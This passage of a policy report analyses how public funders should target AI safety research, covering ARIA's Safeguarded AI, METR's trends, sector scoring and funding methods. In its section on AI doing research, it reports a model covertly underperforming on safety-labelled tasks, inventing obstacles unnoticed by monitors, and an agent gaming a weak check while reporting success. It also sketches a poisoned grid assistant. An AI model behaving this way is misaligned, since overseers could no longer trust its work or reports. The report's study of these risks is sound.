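| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
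| Evaluations of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| How language models reason internally, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 | 3–4 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Classical theory of machine learning, such as why very large networks don't simply memorise their data, ranked near the bottom. The question favoured usable work, so the ranking may overstate the preference for it. Any project that needs five years or $50 million scores badly on tractability, however valuable it is. On importance alone, research into how models reason would tie for first place.

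Practical work wasn't always tractable either. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cyber or infrastructure security, where engineers know roughly what to build but the projects are large and expensive. A funder with $10 million could therefore reasonably prefer evaluations, while one with a ten-year budget could fund both secure infrastructure and the study of models' reasoning.

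The exact ranking means very little because eight of the top 15 areas received only three or four ratings on each statement. O'Brien and colleagues left out another 29 areas because they had too few ratings. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable because it rests on 16 ratings, but those raters were still judging whether a subject they had chosen to work on deserved money. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

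### What medicine does and doesn't show

People who want more translational research often cite medicine's 17-year delay between research and practice. The figure comes from Balas and Boren (2000), who added up averages from separate studies. A paper took about 0.5 years to be accepted, 0.6 to appear and 0.3 to reach the databases that doctors search. Reviews and textbooks took another 6 to 13 years to include the finding, and clinics took another 9.3 to adopt it. The total is 16.7 to 23.7 years.

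No study followed a set of discoveries for the full 17 years. The longest stage of the estimate is based on nine medical procedures and ends when half of the eligible patients receive the procedure, so a different cut-off would give a different delay. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that they used different start and end points. Some of the delay is useful, because it takes time to find out whether a treatment is safe.

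Funders therefore can't use the 17-year figure to estimate how much translational grants would speed up adoption. The figure is even less useful for AI, where some safety techniques reached products within months.

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced papers that patents later cited. Basic and applied grants didn't differ systematically in how likely patents were to cite their results.

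This finding counts against the assumption that money for basic research rarely leads to anything practical. Most of the effect came through papers that other people used, so a funder who counted only the grant-holders' own patents would have missed most of it. A strict requirement for a named adopter could exclude many such projects, since their eventual users may not exist yet.

The result doesn't show that the two kinds of AI safety research are equally good investments. A patent may cite a paper that contributed very little to the invention, and neither patents nor citations measure whether patients got better. The agency chooses its basic research with health in mind, so these grants resemble Pasteur's work more than Bohr's. The study also spans decades, so it counts citations made 15 years later, which might be far too late for AI.

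### ARIA's attempt to join the two

The UK research agency ARIA is trying to fund both theory and practical use in one programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million, began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027.

The idea is to let AI do difficult work without having to trust it. For example, engineers who want an AI system to help control an electricity grid would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI system would propose a controller and a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the certificate. Finding a certificate can take an enormous search, but checking one takes much less computation. While the controller ran, a monitor would compare the real grid with the model and could switch to a simpler backup.

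The guarantee is only as reliable as the model and the specification. Nobody can yet write "treat claimants' letters as information" as a formula that covers every letter. But an engineer could specify that no payment above £500 goes out without a caseworker's signature, and prove that the payment software enforces this. That would limit the losses from hijacking even if nobody understood why hijacking works.

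In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, programme director Ammann describes how the plan has changed. The first version, from 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that provides such guarantees.

| Part | First plan | By late 2026 |
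|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs | Expanded, with £18 million from the machine-learning part |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy networks, and clinical trials | Mostly cybersecurity, with a £20 million call |

The tools part also covers how people could review AI-written proofs and who should decide which risks are acceptable. The second question is for social scientists as much as mathematicians, since a proof that a blackout has a one-in-a-million chance of happening doesn't establish whether that chance is low enough.

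The machine-learning part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ended before its main phase began. Applications had closed on 1 October 2025 for work that would have lasted until the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, explained that advanced models had improved faster than expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to fund now seemed likely to be developed without it. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding, and a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA was applying the test of additionality, which is whether public money would produce something that would not happen otherwise. Funders rarely apply this test so late and so publicly.

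ARIA then turned the applications part towards cybersecurity. The original plan relied partly on dangerous AI not becoming widely available, but ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledges that events had proved this assumption wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The new aim is more practical but quite different from the first plan, which would have limited what an AI system does. A mathematically verified firewall protects a water company from attackers whether or not they use AI, so on a strict definition it is closer to cyber defence than to AI safety research. The tools could still serve the original purpose later.

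According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), proofs that software is correct have been rare because they take so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or a little over one line per working day. But in an earlier programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software with such proofs withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA is betting that AI can make these proofs affordable.

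It plans to fund three to six teams with roughly £3 million each. In each eight-week cycle, a team will spend six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it meets its specification. An independent team will then spend a week trying to break it, because the specification may be incomplete or may ignore a route that a real attacker would take. The last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target. This is about as close as a funder has come to using theory and practice to correct each other on a fixed schedule.

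ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has few results to judge so far, and it hasn't yet shown that its tools make any system in use safer. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, and ARIA had marked at least seven of them as closed by September 2026. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Work on the cybersecurity projects was due to begin in September, but in early December ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to name the successful teams "in the coming months".

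### Ten doublings in a three-year grant

ARIA's cancelled £18 million is a small example of a problem that affects all of this research. METR, the independent group that tests advanced models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours a skilled person would need. It found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) during a project lasting m months.

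| Project | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ARIA cycle | 8 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Trial of the hijacking detector | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Longest ARIA cybersecurity project | 15 months | 4.2 | 18 times | 4.2 times |
| A three-year grant | 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times | 32 times |

METR found that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Ten doublings over three years would raise that to about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of one person's work. That exact figure is too uncertain to plan on, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the trend may not last three years. But even at half that pace, a team that started a three-year project with today's best model would finish when models could handle tasks 32 times as long.

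This makes speed very valuable for usable techniques. Suppose the benefits office will replace its agent in two years, and the detector won't work on the new one. A project that delivers after six months protects the office for 18 months, while one that delivers after 21 months protects it for three. The agency can also ask for work that outlasts the detector, such as a collection of real hijacking attempts and a procedure for retraining the detector, which could be useful for later agents.

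Fundamental research can also become outdated. A detailed map of one model's internals may be out of date before a journal publishes it. A result that holds for any system trained in a certain way stays useful as long as developers train systems that way, and a good specification of what an agent may do with public money should stay useful even longer. A funder could ask applicants which of their findings would still hold for a different model, and pay for early experiments on two or three models to check.

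Fast progress can also be a reason to fund slow projects. If the danger comes from systems that are three years away, a detector for today's agent won't reduce it, and work on a theory that takes three years to develop has to start now. A funder who is unsure when stronger systems will arrive has a good reason to support some slow work now, reviewing it regularly and keeping the freedom to stop it, as ARIA did.

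### Can AI do the research?

If AI can do the fundamental work, the three years might shrink to months. This is already happening where a computer can check the answer. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system called Aria (unrelated to the British agency) that proved 4,257 mathematical statements in about 16 days. One AI agent wrote proofs, a checker accepted or rejected them, and another agent repaired the failures. People only had to start the run, though they had in effect chosen the problem, since the statements came from an existing library for reasoning about software.

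It is harder to be confident when nobody has written down exactly what counts as success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents built proven tools for checking other programs' answers, warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. It proposes trusting no agent and protecting the specifications from agents, which leaves people responsible for getting the specifications right. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

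A model may also do worse work on safety than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks and described the work either as safety research or as capability research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items under the capability label and about 10% under the safety label, and it didn't mention that it was holding back. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

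The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, sound harmful, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the problem isn't inevitable. But the gap grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

This is awkward for fundamental safety research in particular. Researchers who study deception often have to build a deceptive model first, and a well-behaved assistant might resist such a request without saying so. A weak result could then mean that the idea was bad or that the AI system didn't try, and in the second case a funder would cancel a good project. Teams can test for this by using OpenAI's method of giving the system the same task under two descriptions. They can't rely on another AI system to catch every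 problem. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed for the UK institute, and in 51% when it could also see the reasoning of the model under review.

AI therefore changes what limits each project. In fundamental research, it can produce proofs and experiments cheaply, but people still have to choose the question and judge whether the answer applies to real systems. In a trial at the benefits office, AI can write the detector in an afternoon, but collecting the new mail still takes six months. An agency that budgets for either project as if programmers' time were most of the cost will soon misallocate its money.

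## Which areas of use should public programmes target?

A six-month trial on real mail needs an office that will share its mail and change its procedures if the detector works. Some areas of use have many such offices and others have almost none, so a funder that wants usable results has to choose where to work as well as what to study. Health care is the best all-round choice at present, because hospitals can act on a finding and hold the records needed to check it. A funder most concerned with the size of the possible harm could reasonably prefer electricity grids and other infrastructure, and one that wants to work where companies won't could prefer chatbots.

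### Five criteria

Severity is how badly a failure harms each person it affects. A misdirected benefit payment can leave someone unable to pay their rent, while a missed tumour can be fatal. The number of people exposed matters separately, because moderate harm to millions can outweigh grave harm to a few dozen.

Funders can use neglect by companies as a proxy for additionality, because they can see whether suppliers are working on a problem at all but cannot observe what a supplier would have done without a grant.

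The area also needs somebody with the authority, the staff and a reason to use the research results. For example, a hospital can quickly switch off a faulty tool, but a parent whose child confides in a chatbot can't change how it answers.

Finally, researchers need access to data from real use. Without it, they can't run a trial under those conditions, and they may spend the grant studying failures that rarely happen.

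These criteria often conflict. An area may be neglected because nobody can get the data, or because the only possible adopter would lose money by acting.

### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure neglect. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

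Papers on high-stakes uses and business liabilities made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The counts in the table are split by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research | Some of the search words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 26% | hospital, clinician, health insurance |
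| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% | disinformation, phishing, spam |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% | hallucinations, coding errors |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% | finance, financial |
| Disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% | model cards, audits |
| Behavioural | 16 | 6 | 38% | sycophancy, addictive, persuasion |
| Commercial | 16 | 5 | 28% | marketing, hiring |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% | copyright law, data attribution |

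The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers (67 of 1,527 and 217 of 3,578 after the adjustment), so they don't mean that 96% of companies' safety research ignores these subjects. Some of the 67 and 217 papers aren't about safety. A paper on summarising hospital notes faster could be included, for example. Going by the fourth column, about 114 of the papers in the table are safety research, roughly a sixth of all the safety papers.

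Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six in medicine and nearly seven on misinformation. On accuracy, where mistakes annoy paying customers, the two published almost the same number of papers. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on moderation and filtering.

Software picked out the safety papers in two steps. It first kept about half of the papers, those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust". An OpenAI language model then screened their titles and abstracts, rejected around two thirds of them, and put each of the rest into one of eight categories. The counts in the table come from a separate keyword search.

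That search could miss a lot. A paper on errors in cancer diagnosis wouldn't count as medical if its abstract used the words "patients" and "doctors" but not "hospital" or "clinician". The behavioural list has no word for suicide, loneliness or mental health, but it includes "reward-hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole in its training. The dataset lacks 92 abstracts and seems to lack the main paper on InstructGPT, which had 13,000 citations. It also leaves out system cards, where companies report much of their testing.

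The true shares are therefore probably higher than 4% and 6%, although some keywords also matched irrelevant papers. Small differences mean little, because the paper names three different OpenAI models as the one that sorted the papers. Still, it found only nine company papers on medicine in five years, and no plausible correction would raise that number enough to show a thriving field of published research.

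### Priorities by area of harm

The 2026 Singapore Consensus supplements its technical agenda with a list of the most urgent research for seven areas of harm.

| Area of harm | Some of the research the contributors want |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of models' attacking skills, tools that favour defenders, faster patching |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker, filters for training data, screening of DNA orders |
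| Child safety and image-based abuse | Shared data filters, removal of the ability to make fake nudes, detection tools and watermarks |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Measures of flattery, trials of effects on users, monitoring to find vulnerable users |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions, confinement, live monitoring, ways to identify agents |
| Open-weight models | Tests of deliberate retraining for harm, lasting removal of dangerous knowledge, tracing of harmful copies |
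| Loss of control | Tests that still work on models that notice them, ways to check AI that supervises other AI |

The contributors think the science of child safety is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. A funder might do more good by paying for a shared standard, and for engineers to help companies implement it, than by paying for another detector. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody yet knows how to make their safeguards reliably survive retraining.

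The list is organised by type of harm, although budgets and adopters are often organised by sector, and health care has no entry of its own. The Consensus also covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes a program built just to look for strokes on brain scans. A funder using only the list would miss most of the problem that the largest American programme in this field is trying to solve.

### What the UK chose when it funded by area of use

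The UK organised its Systemic AI Safety Grants by where people use AI, and excluded work on models themselves. For misinformation, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* included helping people trust legitimate content but excluded making a model's answers more factual. The suggested projects covered ten sectors, including emergency services, finance, and food, water and energy.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that a funding round drew more than 300 applications. Over 150 reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute picked 20. Each project got up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

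Six of the 20 titles concern AI agents used on computers, in courts, in telecoms networks or in games. Others cover clinical language models, high-hazard workplaces, investment, self-driving vehicles and wearables such as smart glasses. A project on how AI should choose between options that are roughly on a par also won a grant, so organising the programme by area of use didn't exclude fundamental questions. None of the titles mentions chatbots or mental health.

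Some teams included an organisation likely to use the findings. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is part of the project on high-hazard workplaces, and the regulator would be well placed to put the findings into its guidance. Two other projects study how agents compete and cooperate in games or simulated groups, and it isn't obvious who would change a procedure because of the results.

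The AI Safety Institute (since renamed) set out its aims for the first phase in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*. It wanted to understand the risks in key sectors, build a research community and find measures worth promoting later, and it never promised finished techniques. There appear to be no published figures showing that a project reduced harm, and few teams could have produced them with £200,000 and about a year.

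### Health care: tools that get worse in use

A medical AI tool can pass every test before approval and then perform worse in use because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes how its laboratory reports results or starts to admit older patients.

*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes a study of 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals, where shifts in the data made a model's predictions worse by a clinically meaningful amount. Retraining the model when the data shifted raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the Covid-19 pandemic. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the problem than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. If 0.44 is the difference between the same model with and without retraining,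 the model scored at most 0.56 without it.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies in which over 90% of AI models could degrade over time. That figure comes from 128 pairings of models and datasets in several fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

Medical AI gets little monitoring after deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI by December 2026, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a figure that only 9% of the tools on the FDA's register had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm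 to Bedside* describes such surveillance as "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated".

ARPA-H, the US agency for high-risk health research, set up a programme to automate checks on clinical AI tools in use. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* states that no clinical AI model is regularly tested in use and that doctors notice failing tools mainly by intuition. The first claim is probably too strong, since some vendors do monitor their products, though incompletely.

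Monitoring an AI tool's accuracy requires knowing the correct diagnoses. Having specialists review each case is too expensive, so PRECISE-AI teams first write software that works out the diagnosis from other evidence, such as a later pathology result for a tumour that the tool reported on a scan. Other software then compares the tool's answers with these diagnoses, raises an alarm if accuracy drops, looks for the cause, and corrects the tool or suggests a correction. The programme also funds ways to tell clinicians how uncertain a tool is, shared data systems, and an independent team to verify all the teams' results. ARPA-H wants the alarms to reach clinicians, hospital managers, developers and regulators.

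ARPA-H asks each monitoring team to start with two clinical uses and expand to four, according to its *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*. Teams that collect the data need three sites for each use at first, and five later. Outpatient clinics in the same hospital system count as separate sites. Because these clinics may share scanners and record systems, success at three of them would be modest evidence that the software would work in hospitals elsewhere. ARPA-H wants most of the new software to be open source, which would let hospitals outside the programme use it.

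The law limits automatic correction, since a developer may update a marketed tool only in ways that the FDA cleared in advance. Correction can also go wrong statistically. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses how treatment changes the outcome researchers use to grade the tool. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without help. Doctors treat them all and save 40. Only 20 deteriorate, so in the records the alarm appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 60%. Software that retrained the tool on those records could teach it to ignore the patients it helps most.

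PRECISE-AI asked applicants to assume a July 2025 start and budget for three years, and it doesn't seem to have published results yet. Smaller public contracts address parts of the same problem. For example, the FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a jury of language models that checks AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations (Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). If three models are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 90% of the time, and models trained on similar data may well share mistakes.

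ECRI, a non-profit, will work with the FDA to track devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's representative Marcus Schabacker advised anyone buying such a device to agree on how to notice when it goes wrong and who has the authority to switch it off.

### Critical infrastructure and cyber defence

AI can threaten a power grid from outside, by helping attackers, or from inside, through the tools operators use. *SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how the threat from inside might work.

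In one scenario, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals, incident reports and supplier advisories. An attacker alters one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks correct but is unsafe, and a tired engineer accepts it. The operation strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other software reuses the same false information and delays the repair. The scenario is useful even if no such incident has happened, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

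Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what the assistant can do. It could read manuals but not send commands, a person would have to approve changes, and operators would still be able to reverse them. They also propose measuring how long it takes to contain a problem after someone detects it, and a translational project could try to shorten that time.

Much AI security research is poorly suited to control rooms. Researchers often assume that they can inspect the model and test it offline, but vendors keep the workings of their models secret and operators have few chances to test anything. Operators also run old equipment that they can't stop. They can't use a technique that requires shutting down the control room for a week, even if it performs well in a paper.

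Public programmes spend far more on the outside threat. The UK's new £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities addresses that threat, but it is too recent to have results. The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded two projects on AI inside hazardous workplaces and telecoms networks, which received at most £400,000 in total.

Finding flaws may not remain the difficult part of securing software. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have increased the number of flaws people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If a water company already can't test and install every repair, a centre that sends it ten times as many warnings won't make it proportionally safer. The Singapore Consensus lists faster patching among its priorities, and extra public money would probably do more there than in finding flaws.

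### AI agents acting for businesses and public bodies

An agent with access to a claims database can do more harm than one that only drafts text, because it can pay the wrong people. Besides hijacking, agents can misread a goal, delete records or pass an error on to other agents. Most of these failures waste money and time, but they are much more serious when the agent decides who gets treatment or income.

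A companion report to the Consensus gives ten principles for managing such agents. At the benefits office, least privilege would mean the agent can open only the claim it is working on. Traceable identity and auditability would let an investigator establish which agent approved a payment and why, and interruptibility would let a caseworker stop the agent partway through a task. According to the report, some principles are well established, while others, especially for groups of agents and for components from many suppliers, are still research problems. An office can put the established principles in a contract without waiting for a research grant.

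ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme funds both an AI agent and its supervisor. The programme made its awards in September 2026 and has $62.7 million over four years for an AI system that looks after people with heart failure between appointments. Three companies are building versions that talk to patients. One version uses rules written by clinicians to check every proposed action against approved treatment protocols, so a persuasive conversation alone can't change a prescription.

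A team at Stanford University is building the supervisor. It filters out unusual behaviour, applies fixed rules, and sends difficult cases to a second agent, which investigates them and explains each of its conclusions. According to ARPA-H, Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 medical centres in the programme, will use the agents in "shadow mode", where they process real cases without affecting care, and in randomised trials. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

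The ARPA-H programme is close to ideal for translational research because it has adopters, real patients and an outside examiner, but it is also largely a capability programme. ARPA-H hasn't said how much of the money goes to supervision. It expects the agents to save $28 billion a year, so companies have a strong reason to build them without public money. The Stanford supervisor, which has no results yet, is the part most likely to depend on public money, particularly if it works with agents from competing suppliers.

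### Chatbots used by vulnerable people

Several suicides have involved chatbots. The Consensus describes cases in which models confirmed and supported harmful beliefs and plans. Families have sued Character.AI, alleging that its companion chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots.

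These cases don't show how often chatbots cause harm. People already in distress may be more likely to talk to a chatbot, and some of them may get help from it. A randomised comparison would separate the chatbot's effect from the distress users already had. The Consensus proposes a similar approach, in which a developer releases a new version gradually and studies its effects on mental health, as doctors do in clinical trials.

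Rare harms are difficult to detect in a trial. Suppose that one user in 100,000 has a crisis in a given week, and that a developer gives a new version of a chatbot to 100,000 people for a week. The developer should expect one crisis if the new version leaves the risk unchanged and two if it doubles the risk. But two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the risk were unchanged. The developer would need a much larger trial or a more common warning sign, such as the share of conversations in which the chatbot agrees with a delusion. It could also monitor conversations for users who seem to be in danger, though this would reduce users' privacy to some extent.

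Public funding for this area is hard to find. ARPA-H has a programme called Chatbot Accuracy and Reliability Evaluation, which appears in the acknowledgements of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Judging by its name, the programme concerns whether answers are correct, which is a different problem from a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking late into the night without saying anything false. It doesn't seem to have published results on vulnerable users.

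The companies hold nearly all the evidence and have legal reasons to keep it private. Strauss and colleagues suggest graded access. Approved academics would get limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection in return. A research council can't create such a system with a grant, but it could pay for the software and secure rooms once a legislature had set the system up.

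### The case for following the most capable models

Dividing the money by area of use may be the wrong approach. Many agents run on models from the same few companies, so a weakness in one model can appear in hospitals, benefits offices and control rooms at once. A method that cut agent hijackings by 30% in each of ten equally important areas would do three times as much good as one that ended them in a single area.

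*Large language models require a new form of oversight* applies similar reasoning within hospitals, where a general model may do dozens of jobs. The paper proposes monitoring abilities that many jobs share instead of monitoring each job separately. It keeps individual testing for high-risk devices, so some of the work would still be organised by use.

The argument is weaker for failures that begin outside the model. A hospital won't learn from a better model that its new scanner labels images differently, and a better model won't give a caseworker the authority to stop a payment. A funder can often find out where a failure begins by having the office that uses the model try others. If the failure disappears with another model, the money should probably go to work on the model, but if it persists through three models, the cause is more likely to be in the office.

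Public money probably also adds less to safety work on the models themselves, where developers employ large safety teams, unless developers neglect a problem or it needs an independent tester.

The opposing view is most convincing on loss of control. If a very capable system escaped human control, the harm wouldn't stay in one sector, and a safeguard built for one sector, such as a detector at a benefits office, wouldn't contain it. A funder who considers this the main danger should fund work on advanced models directly and divide only the remaining money by area of use.

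### Scoring the four areas

The table scores each area from 1 to 5 on the five criteria. On every criterion, a higher score means a stronger case for public money. The scores are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and a well-informed person could easily change several of them by a point.

| Area | Severity | People exposed | Neglect | Able adopter | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
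| Health care | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Critical infrastructure | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI agents | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Chatbots | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Infrastructure scores low on neglect because a large security industry already sells protection. Agents also score low because their buyers complain when money goes missing. The next table shows the total scores, first with equal weights and then with some criteria weighted four times as heavily as the others.

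| Area | Equal weights | Severity and exposure count more | Neglect counts more | Adopter and data count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 19 | 40 | 31 | 43 |
| Critical infrastructure | 17 | 47 | 23 | 32 |
| AI agents | 16 | 34 | 22 | 40 |
| Chatbots | 17 | 44 | 32 | 26 |

Three of the areas rank first under some set of weights. Agents can't rank first under any, because health care scores at least as high on every criterion. That would change if agents spread so widely that they exposed more people than medical tools do, which could happen soon. The ranking also doesn't rule out a good individual project on agents. The hijacking detector has an office to work in, real mail to test on and a measurable number to reduce, and many hospital projects won't have all three.

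Adding the scores assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is doubtful for the last two criteria, because a technique that nobody can adopt prevents no harm, however severe the harm is. Multiplying the scores penalises low scores more heavily, and gives health care 768, infrastructure 300, agents 288 and chatbots 200.

By this measure, a single change could raise the score for chatbots more than for any other area. If researchers could get data as good as a hospital's, the score for access would rise from 1 to 4 and the product from 200 to 800, ahead of health care. A government worried about chatbots should therefore try to secure access to the companies' records before it pays many people to study chatbots.

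## Which ways of funding get safety research into use?

No study seems to have compared ways of funding AI safety research by how often the results reach a deployed system. Research on energy, defence and vaccines offers some guidance. Small early grants help young companies build prototypes, and a promise to buy can speed up the use of a nearly finished product if the buyer can describe in advance what it wants.

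### Six ways to pay for the same detector

Suppose the government wants a hijacking detector in every benefits office. It could pay for one in at least six ways.

| Way of funding | Who chooses the problem | Who bears the cost of failure | How a result reaches an adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Researchers, within the terms of a call | The funder | Researchers publish it and look for an adopter |
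| State institute with its own researchers | The institute | The government | Staff use it themselves or pass it to companies and officials |
| Programme run by a director | The director | The funder, until the director stops the project | The director recruits adopters and can write trials into contracts |
| Prize | The funder, though entrants choose the method | Mostly the entrants | Winners sell it, or the rules make them release it |
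| Fund shared with companies and charities | The partners together | The partners | A partner company may adopt it |
| Purchase commitment | The buyer | The developer | The buyer has already agreed to pay for it |

People often call the director's programme the ARPA model, after the agency that became DARPA. A director usually serves for a fixed term, sets several teams to work on one problem, and can move money from a failing team to a better one.

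Shifting risk onto researchers saves public money only if they can afford to bear it. A security company might spend a year on a detector in the hope of a prize, but a university team has to pay its staff every month. Even grants can shift some of the risk. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that gives projects £50,000 to £200,000, paid monthly in arrears after researchers report on milestones. The institute still loses its money if the idea fails, but a small charity has to cover the first month's wages itself.

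Kraprayoon suggests matching the funding method to the technology's maturity, with fast grants for fundamental questions, DARPA-style programmes for risky work with security uses, and purchase commitments where the milestones are clear. Kraprayoon cites an earlier US fast-grant scheme in which more than 10% of projects were tied to transformative results, but gives no comparable figure for ordinary grants. This isn't enough to show that faster funding helped.

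### What small grants can do

Some of the best evidence on grants comes from *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell's study of small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for research funding. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received grants. Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should have been similar apart from the grant.

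A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. That amounts to one extra funded company for every 11 grants, or about $1.7 million in grants per extra company. A follow-up grant of about $1 million had no such effect. Howell concludes that the first grant works by paying for a prototype, which shows investors whether the idea is good. However, venture capital is a poor measure of success for safety techniques that protect people other than the buyer, because few investors will back a product without customers.

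A later study by Howell and colleagues, *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), bears on whether the funder or the company should choose the problem. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. Conventional competitions asked for a specific technology, while open ones invited companies to propose anything the Air Force might find useful. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points and made it more likely to get an ordinary military contract later, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either.

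Some of the difference may be because the open competitions attracted younger companies. Still, the study is evidence that without specifying the problem, a funder can get something used. However, every entrant knew who the customer was, whereas a university team answering a general call for safety research usually doesn't.

### The Alignment Project

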